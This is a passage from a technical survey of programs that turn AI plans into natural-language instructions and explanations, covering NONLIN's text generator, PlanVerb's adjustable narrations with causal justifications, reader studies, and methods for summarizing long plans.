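Both Ulm assistants relied on sentences that people had written in advance. Bercher and colleagues store text templates with the actions of their planning model, and Köhn, Wichlacz and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Instructions at Different Levels of Abstraction*, note that ROBERT's instructions are fixed sentences stored in the same way. Such sentences are enough for showing one step per screen. Instructions for a whole plan need connected text, which nobody can write in advance because each problem may lead to a different plan.

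Natural language generation is the study of programs that write text from data. Reiter (1996), in *Building Natural Language Generation Systems*, lists business letters and weather reports among their typical outputs. Plans also looked like promising input because planning researchers largely agree on what a plan contains, so a single program might be able to explain plans for subjects as different as cookery and central heating. Mellish and Evans (1989), in *Natural Language Generation from Plans*, built such a program for NONLIN, the planner described earlier, and then examined why its texts were clumsy.

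### From a car fault to a page of instructions

In their demonstration, a diagnostic program asks questions about a car that won't start. A user who doesn't know the answer can type "how". If the question is whether there is a spark at the distributor, NONLIN responds to "how" with a plan of six steps:

1. Remove the dirt cover from the engine.
2. Pull the coil lead off the distributor cap.
3. Walk to the cab.
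4. Start the engine.
5. Walk back to the front of the car.
6. Check the coil lead for a spark.

The text generator receives these steps, the facts that connect them and the hierarchy they came from. Steps 2, 4, 5 and 6 belong directly to the task of testing the spark. Removing the cover is part of gaining access to the distributor, and walking to the cab is part of starting the engine. The generator therefore describes the first four steps in the section on testing the spark and puts the other two in sections of their own.

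NONLIN's method for testing the spark specifies only that the check comes last. The rest of the order depends on where the user is standing. The user has to be at the wheel to start the engine, and walking to the front of the car makes that condition false. The walk therefore threatens a causal link, so the user has to start the engine before walking to the front.

The program turns this into English in four stages. In the first, message planning, it decides what to say and roughly in what order, and writes the result in a formal notation. The message about starting the engine has three main parts:

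| Part of the message | What it expresses | Wording in the text |
|---|---|---|
| hypo_result | what would happen if the user walked to the front now | "If ... now", the user won't be at the wheel "afterwards" |
| prereqs | what starting the engine requires | "However", the user must be at the wheel to start the engine |
| neccbefore | which of the two must come first | "Therefore before going to the front of the car you must start the engine." |

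The second stage, message simplification, applies rewrite rules to this notation. The first version of the message has the user wait for nothing and then start the engine, because the program always includes a step for waiting on other parts of the plan. It also describes the walk as achieving a state in which the mechanic is at the front of the car. The rules delete the empty wait, replace the mechanic with the user and turn the change of location into "go to".

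In another example, the program uses three rules to simplify a sentence that begins "In order to get you to have washed the baby". The first is that the only way to have done something is to do it. The second is that you wait only once there is nothing else to do, and the third is that "before" can express a prerequisite that is itself an action. The result is an instruction to undress the baby and wait for the bath to fill before you wash the baby.

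In the third stage, the program builds sentence structures. Each pattern in the message has a rule that supplies a sentence frame with gaps. The rule for hypo_result joins two clauses with "if", putting the first in the present tense with "now" and the second in the future tense with "afterwards". Further rules fill the gaps until the program reaches its dictionary, which has a verb for every action and a fixed phrase for every object. The program also chooses between "the engine" and "it" at this stage.

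These structures do not yet have a word order. In the last stage, the program uses ordering rules to put each verb before its objects and the objects before any adverbs, and it adds the right word endings.

The finished section, about 165 words long, lists the four activities, explains two of the orderings, gives the instructions and states that the user has finished testing the spark. The second ordering is like the first. You have to pull off the coil lead before starting the engine because afterwards you will no longer be at the front of the car.

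Unlike Seegebarth and colleagues' threat records, this text states which fact each ordering protects. But more than half of its words explain that nobody can be in two places at once. The sentence telling the user that to start the engine "you must be at it" is also misleading, because "it" means the wheel but seems to refer to the engine.

### How the shape of the plan becomes the shape of the text

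A plan of 30 steps is too long to describe in one passage, so the program uses the hierarchy to divide it into sections. It first describes the plan at the most abstract level, then explains how each task breaks down, level by level, until it reaches the executable steps.

The steps of one task aren't always next to each other in the plan. In Tate's house-building plan, installing the services includes the rough wiring and, much later, the finished plumbing. In between, someone has to put up the plaster board and lay the floor, which are part of decorating. Omitting these steps from the section on the services would leave the timing of the others unexplained, so the program adds every step that lies on a path between two of the task's own steps. Mellish and Evans call these additions "intruders".

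The program then looks at how the steps in the section connect, and chooses a way of presenting them:

| Shape in the plan | Presentation in the text |
|---|---|
| an abstract task | a titled section with an introduction, a body and a closing sentence |
| one step that opens the way to several others | forwards: when you have done A, you can do B and C |
| several steps that must all come before another | backwards: before you can do A, you must do B and C |
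| a group of steps with no links from its interior to the rest of the plan | a single activity for now, with its own section later if it is complex |
| steps with no fixed order | one after the other, joined by "meanwhile" |

If a section mentions abstract tasks, the program treats each as a single block. One block comes before another only if all of its steps come before all of the other's. This is rarely true, so at higher levels much of the plan appears to happen in parallel.

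The program includes a fact about a precondition or effect only if that fact explains why one step comes before another, either because the earlier step provides it or because the later step would destroy it. If the plan contains no such fact, the text gives the order without a reason.

### Why the texts stayed clumsy

The program produced a fairly good recipe for paprika potatoes with sausages from a plan that Mellish and Evans had written by hand to imitate a planner's output. The plan contained too little information for the program to justify the order of the steps. They think this hardly matters in a recipe, because people follow recipes more or less blindly.

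The text about installing the services is much harder to read. It starts from the finished electrical work and goes backwards through everything that must happen before it, down to the rough wiring and plumbing. It then goes forwards through many of the same steps as instructions. It mentions painting the house and laying the floor three times each.

Mellish and Evans attribute much of the trouble to the plans. Programmers tend to structure a planner's hierarchy to make plans convenient to generate, and a person would often group the steps differently. The car plan has too many levels for such a simple job, so removing the dirt cover gets its own titled section. The section's only sentence ends by saying that readers "will have finished gaining access to the distributor". The house-building plan has too few levels, and its long section on services should have been split into several shorter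 ones.

NONLIN makes this worse because it doesn't allow a task to appear in its own breakdown. "Start the engine" therefore has to exist twice, once as the whole task and once as the step that completes it. The resulting text tells the user to go to the cab and start the engine, "and you will have finished starting it".

The planner's concepts also match ordinary language poorly. When a plan leaves two steps unordered, either can come first. "In any order" would be accurate, but the program writes "meanwhile", which suggests doing both at once. That suits stirring a sauce while it heats, but NONLIN treats every action as instantaneous, so the program cannot determine whether "meanwhile" suits other steps. Mellish and Evans knowingly chose the more natural wording, and warn that it could be dangerous where exact execution is critical.

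Effects cause a similar problem. English has different constructions for an effect that happens at once (flipping a switch turns on the light), one that ends the action (you pour water into a bucket until it is full), and one that happens at some point during the action (you use up leftover chicken in cooking a curry). NONLIN represents all three as actions with effects, so the program has to use one neutral wording for them.

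Even the use of pronouns depends on how the planning model represents actions. The cooking model represents frying an onion as a general action, "fry", applied to an object, so the recipe can refer to the onion as "it". The house-building model treats "install rough wiring" as a single name, so the program has no separate "wiring" object to refer back to, and the text repeats the full phrase every time.

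Rewrite rules can repair some of these defects. For example, one rule could define filling a bucket as pouring in water until the bucket is full. But people have to write such rules separately for every domain, and the more of them the program needs, the less it can claim to explain plans in general. (PlanVerb, a later program, uses tags on the parts of an action's description to produce sentences.)

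Missing reasons are harder to supply. In the house-building model, most steps require only that another step be complete. The program can report that the drains come before the rough plumbing, but not why. Mellish and Evans suppose the reason is that the pipes would otherwise be hard to line up. A model that included such facts would be very large, and many of them would be too obvious to mention. The finished plan also omits the alternatives that failed during planning, so the program can't warn readers about mistakes. Mellish and Evans suggest generating text from a record of the planner's search instead.

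Mellish and Evans also criticise their own design. Each rule deals with only a small part of the message, but repetition is a property of the whole text, so they wanted a further stage to revise the style of the entire text. A language model can now do this revision, although it may also change the content. Mellish and Evans had no theory of what makes a text easy to understand and no readers to test their output on, so they relied, "regretfully", on their own intuitions.

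### A hierarchy built for the reader

Three decades later, Köhn and colleagues wrote a planning model whose hierarchy exists mainly to support the instructions. Their program generates instructions for players of the video game Minecraft on how to build a house or a bridge out of blocks. A planner doesn't need a hierarchy for this, because it could place one block after another. They added abstract tasks such as "build a railing" so that the program could refer to railings in its instructions.

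The planner can have the player build a railing in three ways. It can explain the railing block by block, give the short instruction "build a railing", or teach the player by announcing a lesson and then going through the blocks. In the model, the short instruction has the precondition that the player knows what a railing is, and teaching makes this true. A causal link can therefore run from the lesson about the first railing to the short instruction for the second. The plan also contains the block placements behind every instruction, so a player who follows the text correctly gets the right building.

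Between 20 and 25 people tried each kind of instruction for each building:

| Average | Block by block | Teaching | By name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge: seconds to finish | 177.0 | 172.5 | 275.5 |
| Bridge: mistakes | 18.5 | 18.6 | 36.9 |
| Bridge: "good instructions", out of 5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| House: seconds to finish | 171.6 | 239.8 | 244.0 |
| House: mistakes | 14.5 | 23.3 | 29.5 |
| House: "good instructions", out of 5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

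The bridge had unusually shaped railings. Players who only heard the word "railing" needed about 130 seconds to build the first one, compared with 44 seconds for those who were being taught. For the second railing, the short instruction was faster than repeating the block-by-block instructions (13 and 18 seconds, compared with 38). Overall, teaching was as fast as block-by-block instructions, and players liked it significantly better.

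The researchers expected naming to work well for the house, since everyone knows what a wall is. Players did build the walls fastest that way, in 76 seconds rather than 97, but they then took 155 seconds instead of 53 to build the first two rows of the roof. The planner had chosen a sensible unit, a row of four blocks, but the sentence generator described its position in terms of "the back right corner of the previous wall", and players struggled to work out where it went. A hierarchy that suits the reader is therefore not enough if the sentences are hard to understand. Köhn and colleagues propose giving the planner the sentence generator's estimate of how difficult each instruction is to express, so that the planner can avoid the difficult ones.

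### Translating a proof line by line

Explaining a single step needs much less text planning. The proofs that Seegebarth and colleagues generate already determine what to mention and in what order, so a program can translate them with one template per axiom. Bercher and colleagues use two templates. If a step supports another step, the text is "This provides that ..., needed to ...". If it is part of an abstract task, the text is "Do this to ...". Phrases written for the domain fill the gaps, and in the first sentence the step being explained replaces "this".

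Bercher and colleagues' proof about the SCART cable applies axioms six times, but the text expresses only three. The other three let abstract tasks inherit causal links from their parts, a step the researchers expect users to find obvious. Ulm University's tool PANDA Explanation automatically translates its proofs into English and German.

For the parcel plan, the first template would produce this answer to the question of why the robot takes the key:

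> Taking the key provides that the robot has the key, needed to unlock the door. This provides that the door is unlocked, needed to enter the office. This provides that the robot is in the office, needed to put down the parcel. This provides that the parcel is in the office, needed to achieve the goal.

Every sentence is correct, but the text is tiring to read after four links. The same difficulty arises with ontologies, the fact stores that ROBERT uses to explain materials. *Referring Expressions in Ontological Explanations*, a master's thesis proposal from Ulm University, notes that translating axioms directly often produces long, repetitive text.

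Speck's *Entwicklung einer Methode zur graphischen Darstellung von Planerklärungen* (2013) shows how much a translation can condense, using an eleven-line proof that a smartphone user has to press "new appointment". Speck displays such proofs graphically, either within the plan or separately. Gesell's thesis, *Textual Representation of Plan Explanations* (2012), starts from a single sentence about the same step: pressing the button is necessary for configuring the appointment, which is needed for pressing "OK", which is necessary for the goal. The sentence is short, but it still contains names such as "press_newAppointment" and leaves out the facts that connect the steps.

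To improve on such sentences, Gesell divides the work into the six tasks that Reiter and Dale (1997) describe in *Building applied natural language generation systems*:

| Task | What Gesell's program does |
|---|---|
| Content determination and discourse planning | converts the proof into a tree of short messages |
| Sentence aggregation | combines messages into longer sentences and deletes repeated information |
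| Lexicalization | chooses a sentence fragment for each message and inserts readable names for the steps |
| Referring expression generation | replaces repeated names with "it", "that" or "which" |
| Linguistic realization | produces the final string of words and punctuation |

Lexicalization makes the most visible difference. In the simplest version, a step appears in the output as "press_Home.EMail". In the most advanced version, it appears as "pressing the [eMail] button", because someone has supplied the phrase in each grammatical form the program might need. Pronouns then replace several repetitions of such phrases.

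The attempt to add variety is less successful because the program calls steps "crucial" and "obligatory" to avoid repeating "necessary". A reader could easily conclude that a crucial step matters more than a necessary one, when all three words translate the same formula. They also exaggerate the proof, which shows only that the step has a purpose in the plan. The advanced version still ends with pressing "send" "establishes a goal", without specifying which goal. Bercher and colleagues' template is duller, but it at least includes the fact that each step provides.

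### Telling a coworker where to put a brick

When a robot and a person work together, sometimes only the robot has the plan. Younes, Bailly and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Verbal Depiction of a Brick Assembly for a Robot Instructing Humans*, studied how such a robot should word its instructions for building something out of LEGO bricks. Their planner uses a hierarchy in which an arch, for example, consists of two pillars and a beam. The robot can therefore begin an instruction with "To finish the red tower", which gives the person a reason for the step and a clue to its location.

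The program works out all the ways of describing a brick's position, selects one according to the chosen style, and then builds the sentence. It uses compass directions instead of left and right, so the same instruction works for people on different sides of the table. It can also leave out whatever is clear from the previous step, as in "Put another one on top".

The researchers ran three online experiments in French. Ten people and the researchers described where a brick should go in a series of scenes. Another 15 people chose the best description of each scene from about five. In the main experiment, 40 people watched the robot place a brick on the screen, then placed the next one as quickly and accurately as they could. They heard four kinds of instructions: the most popular human description, the least popular one, and two generated by the program, only one of which mentioned structures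 such as towers and staircases.

In one scene, the program with structures told people to make a bridge by laying a blue bar across the tops of the staircase and the north tower. Without structures, it told them to align the west side of the bar with the previous cube and leave two studs free to the north.

When the scene contained only one structure to refer to, people were fastest with the most popular human descriptions. They also made more correct placements with these than with the least popular human descriptions and with one of the program's two styles. In the few scenes with more than two structures, people made by far the most correct placements with the program's instructions that didn't refer to structures.

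Younes and colleagues conclude that mentioning structures improves performance, particularly when the reference is unambiguous. The second result is a serious exception, since a long assembly will usually contain several structures. The comparison with human descriptions is also hard to interpret, because the human descriptions differed from the program's sentences in other ways besides their use of structures. In the scene with the bridge, even the least popular human description mentioned the staircase and a pillar.

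Participants rated references to structures more highly (3.98 out of 5) than references to the brick the robot had just placed (3.55). In the complex scenes, however, the style they preferred was not the one that helped them most. The researchers therefore recommend using people's preferences only to select candidate wordings, then choosing among those by how well people carry out the instructions.

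## How can a whole plan be narrated with its reasons?

A mechanic, a researcher looking for a fault and a passer-by need different accounts of the same plan, but Mellish and Evans's program gives all three the same text. In *Verbalization*, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016) let the listener set the amount and kind of detail. They chose the word "verbalization" as a counterpart to "visualization" and used it to mean a robot converting its own experience into language.

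### Three settings for a route

Their robot accompanies visitors and carries objects through three connected buildings at Carnegie Mellon University. Its planner returns a route as a series of points joined by straight lines. A direct translation would begin "I went straight for 8.5 meters and turned left" and continue like that to the destination. This is accurate, but few people in the building think of a corridor in terms of its exact length and the turn at its end.

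Rosenthal and colleagues therefore defined three settings and called the set of their combinations the verbalization space. Abstraction determines the vocabulary, from raw coordinates to corridors and kitchens. Locality determines which part of the route the robot describes, and specificity determines how finely it divides that part.

For a trip from office 3201 to office 7416, a researcher might choose landmarks, the whole route and a detailed narrative. The program labels the points on the route with landmarks and merges neighbouring points with the same label, which leaves seven segments. It then fills in a sentence template for each segment and joins the sentences with "then". The robot reports that it started from the office, went through a corridor, took the elevator, crossed a bridge, passed the kitchen, went through another corridor and arrived. Someone who walked with the robot on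 the seventh floor might choose distances, that floor only and a general picture. The robot would then say only, "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

The researchers ran all 36 combinations on 24 routes. Detailed narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words, depending on the other settings, while summaries averaged 14 to 21 and general pictures 10 to 18. Summaries and general pictures were similar in length because a summary has one phrase per floor, and half of the routes stayed on one floor. This test shows that the settings change the text, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to read it.

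The narrations also contain no reasons. Rosenthal and colleagues mention an office worker who wants to know why the robot was late, but their program could only describe the route it took. A route hardly needs reasons, since every stretch is meant to bring the robot closer to its destination, but in a plan with different kinds of actions, the purposes differ. *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*, by Zhu, Perera and colleagues, extended verbalization from navigation to kitchen work. *PlanVerb*, by Canal, Krivić and colleagues (2022), then extended it to plans in general and added a fourth setting to cover reasons.

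### Tags instead of finished sentences

PlanVerb can narrate plans from any subject area, provided that someone has first added tags to the planning model. A tag supplies one part of a sentence. For the robot with the parcel, the tags on the action "go" might look like this:

| Tag | Value | What the program does with it |
|---|---|---|
| verb | go / walk | picks one of the alternatives at random and puts it in the right tense |
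| subject | ?robot | inserts the name of the robot, or "I" if that robot is the narrator |
| prep | from the ?start | inserts the place, but may leave the phrase out |
| prep | to the ?end ! | inserts the place and always keeps the phrase, because of the exclamation mark |

For a verb such as "put down", the tag is "put (down)", so that the program conjugates only the first word. Facts also have tags, because the program must put goals into words. The tags don't depend on any particular plan, so once someone has written them for the model's actions and facts, the program can narrate any plan made with that model, before, during or after execution.

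The random alternatives make the text less monotonous, but they can also make it less precise. In Canal and colleagues' examples, the robots sometimes go "to" a place and sometimes "towards" it, although they arrive in both cases in the plan.

### Four settings for a plan

PlanVerb keeps the three settings for routes but has to redefine them, because most plans have no floors or turns.

| Setting | For a route | In PlanVerb |
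|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | coordinates; distances and angles; left and right turns; landmarks | A1: real-world values such as coordinates, with durations; A2: names instead of values; A3: no durations; A4: only the essential parts of each sentence |
| Locality | the whole route; one region; the surroundings of one landmark | the whole plan; a range of steps; one action or object |
| Specificity | start and finish; one phrase per floor; every stretch | general picture: only steps that achieve goals; summary: similar steps merged; detailed narrative: every step |
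| Explanation | none | five levels, E1 to E5 |

The explanation levels depend on a distinction between two kinds of reasons. Canal and colleagues call a later step *aⱼ* an immediate justification of an earlier step *aᵢ* if *aᵢ* and every step between the two have a causal link to *aⱼ*:

for every *k* with *i* ≤ *k* < *j*, there is a causal link from *aₖ* to *aⱼ*.

If *aᵢ* has a causal link to *aⱼ* but at least one step between them has no causal link to *aⱼ*, then *aⱼ* is a deferred justification of *aᵢ*. The justification is immediate if every step between them also has a causal link to *aⱼ*.

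The parcel plan has thirteen causal links between its steps, of which seven give immediate justifications and six give deferred ones:

| Later step | Immediate justification of | Deferred justification of |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Take key | 2 go to cabinet | |
| 4 Go to door | | 2 go to cabinet |
| 5 Unlock | 3 take key, 4 go to door | |
| 6 Enter | 4 go to door, 5 unlock | |
| 7 Put down parcel | 6 enter | 1 take parcel |
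| 8 Leave | | 5 unlock, 6 enter |
| 9 Lock | 8 leave | 3 take key, 5 unlock |

Unlocking the door is an immediate justification for taking the key, even though the robot walks to the door in between, because the walk also serves the unlocking. The distinction between immediate and deferred justifications therefore doesn't depend simply on how far apart the actions are. It doesn't depend on importance either, since the link from taking the parcel to putting it down counts as deferred even though it is the point of the whole errand.

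With these definitions, the five levels are:

| Level | What the text includes |
|---|---|
| E1 | the steps in order, without reasons |
| E2 | immediate justifications, with the steps concerned joined in one sentence |
| E3 | also deferred justifications, if the later step achieves a goal |
| E4 | also the goals that the steps achieve |
| E5 | all deferred justifications |

PlanVerb narrates single causal links, which avoids much of the difficulty of choosing among chains. Going to the cabinet begins eleven chains but has only two links to later steps. Even at E5, the text for the parcel plan would need to express at most thirteen links and two goals. The reader can assemble the chains from these.

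PlanVerb omits some reasons at every level. The robot has to put down the parcel before it leaves the office, but only to prevent interference, so there is no causal link for PlanVerb to express. Its sentences also name the two steps that a link connects but not the fact that connects them. "I will take the key so I can unlock the door" is clear enough without *robot has key*, but in a less familiar domain the reader may need the missing fact. Canal and colleagues suggest adding preconditions and effects in future work.

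### From the plan to the sentences

The program has five stages:

1. It builds a graph of the plan's causal links, finds the steps that achieve goals and follows the links backwards from them. In the parcel plan, it starts from putting down the parcel and from locking the door.
2. It writes a script with one entry per step. An entry has four parts: the step, its immediate justifications, its deferred justifications and the goals it achieves. The entry for locking the door would include the goal *door locked* and the immediate connection with leaving the office.
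3. It applies the specificity setting. For a summary, it merges similar steps. For a general picture, it keeps only the entries for steps that achieve a goal.
4. It removes entries that fall outside the chosen locality, and reasons that the chosen explanation level does not include.
5. It turns each remaining entry into a sentence. It builds the clauses from the tags, joins them with a phrase such as "so" or "which will allow me to", and adjusts the tenses.

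Further rules limit repetition. If two steps share a sentence because one immediately justifies the other, neither gets a sentence of its own. But a step that serves as a deferred justification appears twice, first as the purpose of the earlier step and again when the narration reaches it. Below E5, the program also omits deferred justifications from any sentence that already mentions a goal.

A user can also ask about a single step in ordinary English. The program matches the question to a step in the plan and prompts the user to clarify if several steps fit. In one example, the user asks why the robot went to the kitchen and has to specify whether they mean the trip from the entrance or the one from the corridor. The program then lists everything that trip makes possible: checking the kitchen, finding one person, locating another and moving on to the desk. It does not try to choose the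 best of these reasons.

### Merging similar steps

Plans often repeat an action many times with small changes. PlanVerb shortens these passages by action compression. It compares each pair of neighbouring steps that use the same action and merges them in two cases.

In the first, the steps differ in only one object. If a robot grasps A, then B, then C, the program combines the steps into one in which the robot grasps A, B and C. The differing object can also be the one that acts, so two rovers that make the same journey become the joint subject of one sentence.

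In the second case, each step begins where the previous one ends. A robot's moves from A to B, B to C and C to D become a single move from A to D. The program adds B and C as "via" points, except at abstraction level A4. It works through the plan from the beginning, comparing each merged step with the next one, so a run of any length can shrink to a single step.

In a plan for several robots, one robot's steps are rarely consecutive. In an example from Canal and colleagues, a robot called Tomo moves from the kitchen shelf to the coffee table, the narrating robot moves somewhere else, and Tomo then goes to the kitchen counter to leave a paper there. The program therefore splits the plan by robot before compressing it. This makes Tomo's two moves consecutive, so the program summarises them as one trip from the shelf to the counter via the coffee table.

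Compression keeps every step in some form, while the general picture drops whole steps. Other ways of shortening a plan risk losing more of its content.

### The parcel plan at two settings

The following two texts are illustrations written by hand according to PlanVerb's rules, not output from the program. Both cover the whole plan at abstraction level A4. The first is a detailed narrative at E1:

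> I will take the parcel. I will go to the cabinet. I will take the key. I will go to the door. I will unlock the door. I will enter the office. I will put down the parcel. I will leave the office. I will lock the door.

The second is a summary at E4:

> I will take the parcel, which will allow me to later put down the parcel. I will go to the cabinet so I can take the key. I will go to the door, which will allow me to unlock the door and enter the office. I will put down the parcel to achieve the goal of the parcel being in the office. I will leave the office so I can lock the door to achieve the goal of the door being locked.

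The number of sentences falls from nine to five, but the number of words rises from 48 to 82. All the differences between the two texts come from the reasons, because no two neighbouring steps in this plan use the same action and compression therefore has no effect. If the way to the door led through a hallway, the plan would have one more step, which compression would remove.

The second text connects the parcel with the office in its first sentence and identifies the two steps that matter for their own sake, but it never explains what the key is for. Going to the cabinet makes it possible to take the key, which makes it possible to unlock the door. A writer who mentions each step only once has to split this sequence somewhere, and the published rules do not specify where. A different split would explain the key but leave the walk to the cabinet without a reason.

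At E5, the text would add that the key will later allow the robot to lock the door and that unlocking the door will allow the robot to lock it. The second is one of the true but odd reasons that Lindner and Olz criticise.

Canal and colleagues measured how the settings affect narration length, using plans for 53 problems about office robots, planetary rovers and space crew schedules, and plans from five domains with uncertain outcomes. The average word count rose with each explanation level and fell with each level of abstraction. E2 added few words because it mostly joins sentences that would appear anyway, while E5 produced the longest texts.

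### What 42 readers understood

To find out whether the reasons help, Canal and colleagues surveyed 42 people online. More than half were unfamiliar with task planning, and only four were experts. Everyone read two narrations of the same plan, in which two robots do errands in an office. One was a detailed narrative of the bare steps at E1 and the other a summary at E4, both at abstraction level A3. To control for order effects, one group read the detailed narrative first and the other read the summary first. The two groups' results did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

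The participants answered multiple-choice questions about why certain steps were in the plan, and then rated the texts.

| | Bare steps | Summary with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who answered correctly | about half | more than 80% |
| Correct answers to the best-answered question | 61.90% | 97.62% |
| "I don't know", per question | 20% to 40% | at most 2.38% |
| Confidence in the answers, out of 7 | 4.11 | 5.67 |
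| Ease of answering, out of 5 | 2.45 | 4.02 |
| Finding the reasons quickly, out of 5 | 2.30 | 4.12 |
| Grammar, out of 5 | 4.19 | 4.17 |

All the differences except the one in grammar were large and statistically significant. With the summary, at most one person in 42 gave up on any question.

We can't tell from the survey how much of this is due to the reasons, because the two texts also differed in compression. The summary merged similar steps and was organised by robot, which would make any step easier to find. Some participants complained that the bare text was too fine-grained, and a few wanted a separate plan for each robot. Testing a compressed text without reasons and an uncompressed one with them would have separated the two effects.

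The questions also favoured the summary, because they asked for the purpose of a step and the summary often stated it in the same sentence. Readers of the bare text had to work it out from the order of events and their general knowledge. The high scores therefore show that people can find and understand the reasons in PlanVerb's sentences, which is useful to know because generated text can be clumsy. It remains unclear whether readers could do more with the plan, such as notice a pointless step or predict what would go wrong if a robot failed to pick something up.

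On the other hand, about half of the readers of the bare text could not identify why a step was there, even when the correct reason was among the options. This is good evidence that many people can't work out the reasons from a list of steps, even a grammatical one. The result doesn't contradict the home theatre study, which measured confidence, not understanding.

In their comments, some participants said the bare text had too much information and others said it had too little, which Canal and colleagues take as support for adjustable settings. Some wanted to know the underlying reasons for the planner's choices, which causal links do not contain.

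### After PlanVerb

More than a third of the participants asked for pictures or diagrams. Dias Cantareira, Canal and Borgo (2022) responded in *Actor-Focused Interactive Visualization for AI Planning* with a timeline that gives each robot its own row and each step its own symbol. Pointing at a step highlights the steps that enable it and those it enables. Coloured arcs around the symbol show which goals the step brings closer.

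To colour the arcs, the program makes two new plans for each step and goal. One starts from the situation just after the step, and the other from the same situation without the step's effects. If reaching the goal takes longer without those effects, the step has brought the goal closer. The results are only estimates, and the program needs up to five minutes for a plan with 100 steps and ten goals.

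This comparison can reveal needless moves that a narration based on causal links may hide. In an example from PlanVerb's office domain, two of a robot's moves have no coloured arcs. The robot leaves the kitchen shelf and comes straight back, because someone had run the planner with the wrong parameters. A narration could still give a true reason for the first move, that it makes the second possible, as with the detour in the parcel plan.

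In a test with 39 people, Dias Cantareira and colleagues compared static pictures of their display with ordinary bar charts of the schedule. Participants put the goals in the right order about equally often (79% and 76%) and took 12% longer with the new display, which they had never seen before. Even so, 69% found it more useful, while 15% preferred the bar chart. Both kinds of picture came with a written plan but without a PlanVerb narration, so it remains unclear whether people understand more from a display, a text with reasons, or both.

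PlanVerb can change tense as a plan progresses, but it has nothing to report when a step fails. A system developed at about the same time by Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues, described in *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments* (2021), concentrates on failures. It narrates the missions of an underwater robot that inspects wind turbines and turns valves, announcing when an action starts and whether it succeeds. After a failure, it receives the type of fault, the part affected and the risk to the mission, and reports the problem along with the new steps. These reports explain what went wrong and why the plan changed, which someone whose cable has just broken would also want to know. They would complement PlanVerb's reasons, which explain what a step makes possible.

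Other work has extended narration from one plan to two. A robot asked for "a drink" may have a plan for each drink in the house and need to explain its choice. In *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025), the robot records each plan's cost, expected duration and number of steps, works out which plan is better, and narrates only the differences. The user can again set the amount of detail. The narrative explains why the robot prefers one plan to another, which PlanVerb cannot do, but not what the individual steps are for.

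PlanVerb's method of matching a question to a step is its most dated part. It relies on the question's grammar, and people rarely phrase questions in the words of a planning model. *Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of finding the steps relevant to a question, using 180 questions about six plans. It scored each method from 0 to 1, penalising both missed steps and irrelevant ones. A method based on grammar and keywords scored 0.02, a small model that compared meanings scored 0.62, and a large language model scored 0.91.

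Some newer robots also rely on a language model to work out the reasons for a plan's steps. The home robot that Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) describe in *HEXAR* answers questions about its plan by giving a language model the user's instruction, the plan and the status of each step. The robot doesn't compute causal links first, so the model has to infer what each step is for.

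## What can be left out of a long plan without misleading the reader?

PlanVerb's action compression merges similar steps, so the shortened version still covers all of them in some form. Merging isn't enough for a plan with hundreds of different steps, so whoever shortens it has to decide which steps the reader can do without.

Suppose two parcels are waiting in the lobby and the robot can carry only one at a time. The shortest plan has 15 steps. The robot takes the first parcel, fetches the key, unlocks the office and puts the parcel down. It then walks back to the lobby for the second parcel, puts that in the office too, and locks the door. While the robot is in the lobby, the office is unlocked with nobody near it. Locking the door between trips would add two steps, and the goal only requires it to be locked at the end.

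"The robot puts both parcels in the office and locks up" is a true summary of both this plan and the safer 17-step plan. That is enough for someone waiting for the parcels, but it would badly mislead someone responsible for the office.

### Leaving out what the reader can work out

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that cooperative speakers follow a "maxim of quantity", giving as much information as the conversation needs and no more. To apply this to plans, a program has to estimate what the reader will work out unaided. Young's *Using Plan Reasoning in the Generation of Plan Descriptions* treats reading as a kind of planning, in which the reader starts from the partial plan in the text and searches for ways to complete it. How she completes it depends on which plans she prefers and how much reasoning she can manage.

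*Cooperative Plan Identification* (Young, 1999) presents a program that writes plan descriptions using a theory of how people understand them. The program generates candidate descriptions and tests them to find one that is short but still effective. In an experiment, people who followed its instructions made fewer mistakes and achieved a larger share of their goals than people who followed instructions produced by other methods. This is better evidence than a high rating because it shows that people could act on the shorter text. But carrying out a plan is a different task from checking it, so the result may not apply to readers who need to check a plan.

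For the original plan with one parcel, a description of this kind might be "Take the parcel, get the key from the cabinet, leave the parcel in the office and lock up." It names four of the nine steps, and the reader can fill in the walking, unlocking, entering and leaving. In principle, a reader who knows the building and prefers short plans could work out all nine steps from the goal alone, because no other plan is as short. But people might not think of the key until they reached the door.

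Readers can also assume steps that aren't in the plan. Many would assume that the robot puts the key back, but the plan ends with the robot still holding it because no goal involves the key. If a modelling error had produced a plan without the unlocking step, a reader of the short version would probably fill in that step too, and might not notice the error.

A program can avoid misleading omissions by predicting what the reader will conclude. If it predicts that readers will assume the robot locks up between the two trips, the short description would lead them to the wrong plan, so the program has to mention the open door. It can then leave out routine steps and keep the surprising ones. The prediction is hard to get right. If the program models the reader as a planner who always expects the shortest plan, it will wrongly predict that she already expects the door to be open.

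### Describing the strategy instead of the steps

Myers (2006), in *Metatheoretic Plan Summarization and Comparison*, objects to summaries that rely on a plan's formal structure, because that structure suits the planner and may mean little to the user. She says one of Young's methods rates each step by its number of incoming causal links. Her description doesn't match Young's own account of his program well, but the parcel plan shows why such a count would be a bad guide to which steps to keep. Unlocking and locking the door have three incoming links each, more than any other step. A summary that kept only those two steps would omit what the robot does with the parcel.

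Myers instead has an expert describe what matters in the domain. This description, which she calls a metatheory, has three main parts:

| Part | What it records | Example from a rescue plan |
|---|---|---|
| Task feature | whether the plan contains a certain kind of activity | reconnaissance: yes |
| Template feature | a quality of the method chosen for a task, rated low, medium or high | vulnerability to ground fire: high |
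| Role | who or what serves in a certain capacity | observation force: a "green" team |

One example is a plan for special forces to free hostages from a town hall. The full plan has 50 tasks and subtasks, many of them about loading, flying and landing aircraft. The summary shows that the plan includes reconnaissance, fire support, search and rescue cover, and the suppression of enemy air defences, but no diversion. The plan should have high-quality information and low collateral damage, but it is highly vulnerable to ground fire. Only aircraft bring in, move or take out the teams.

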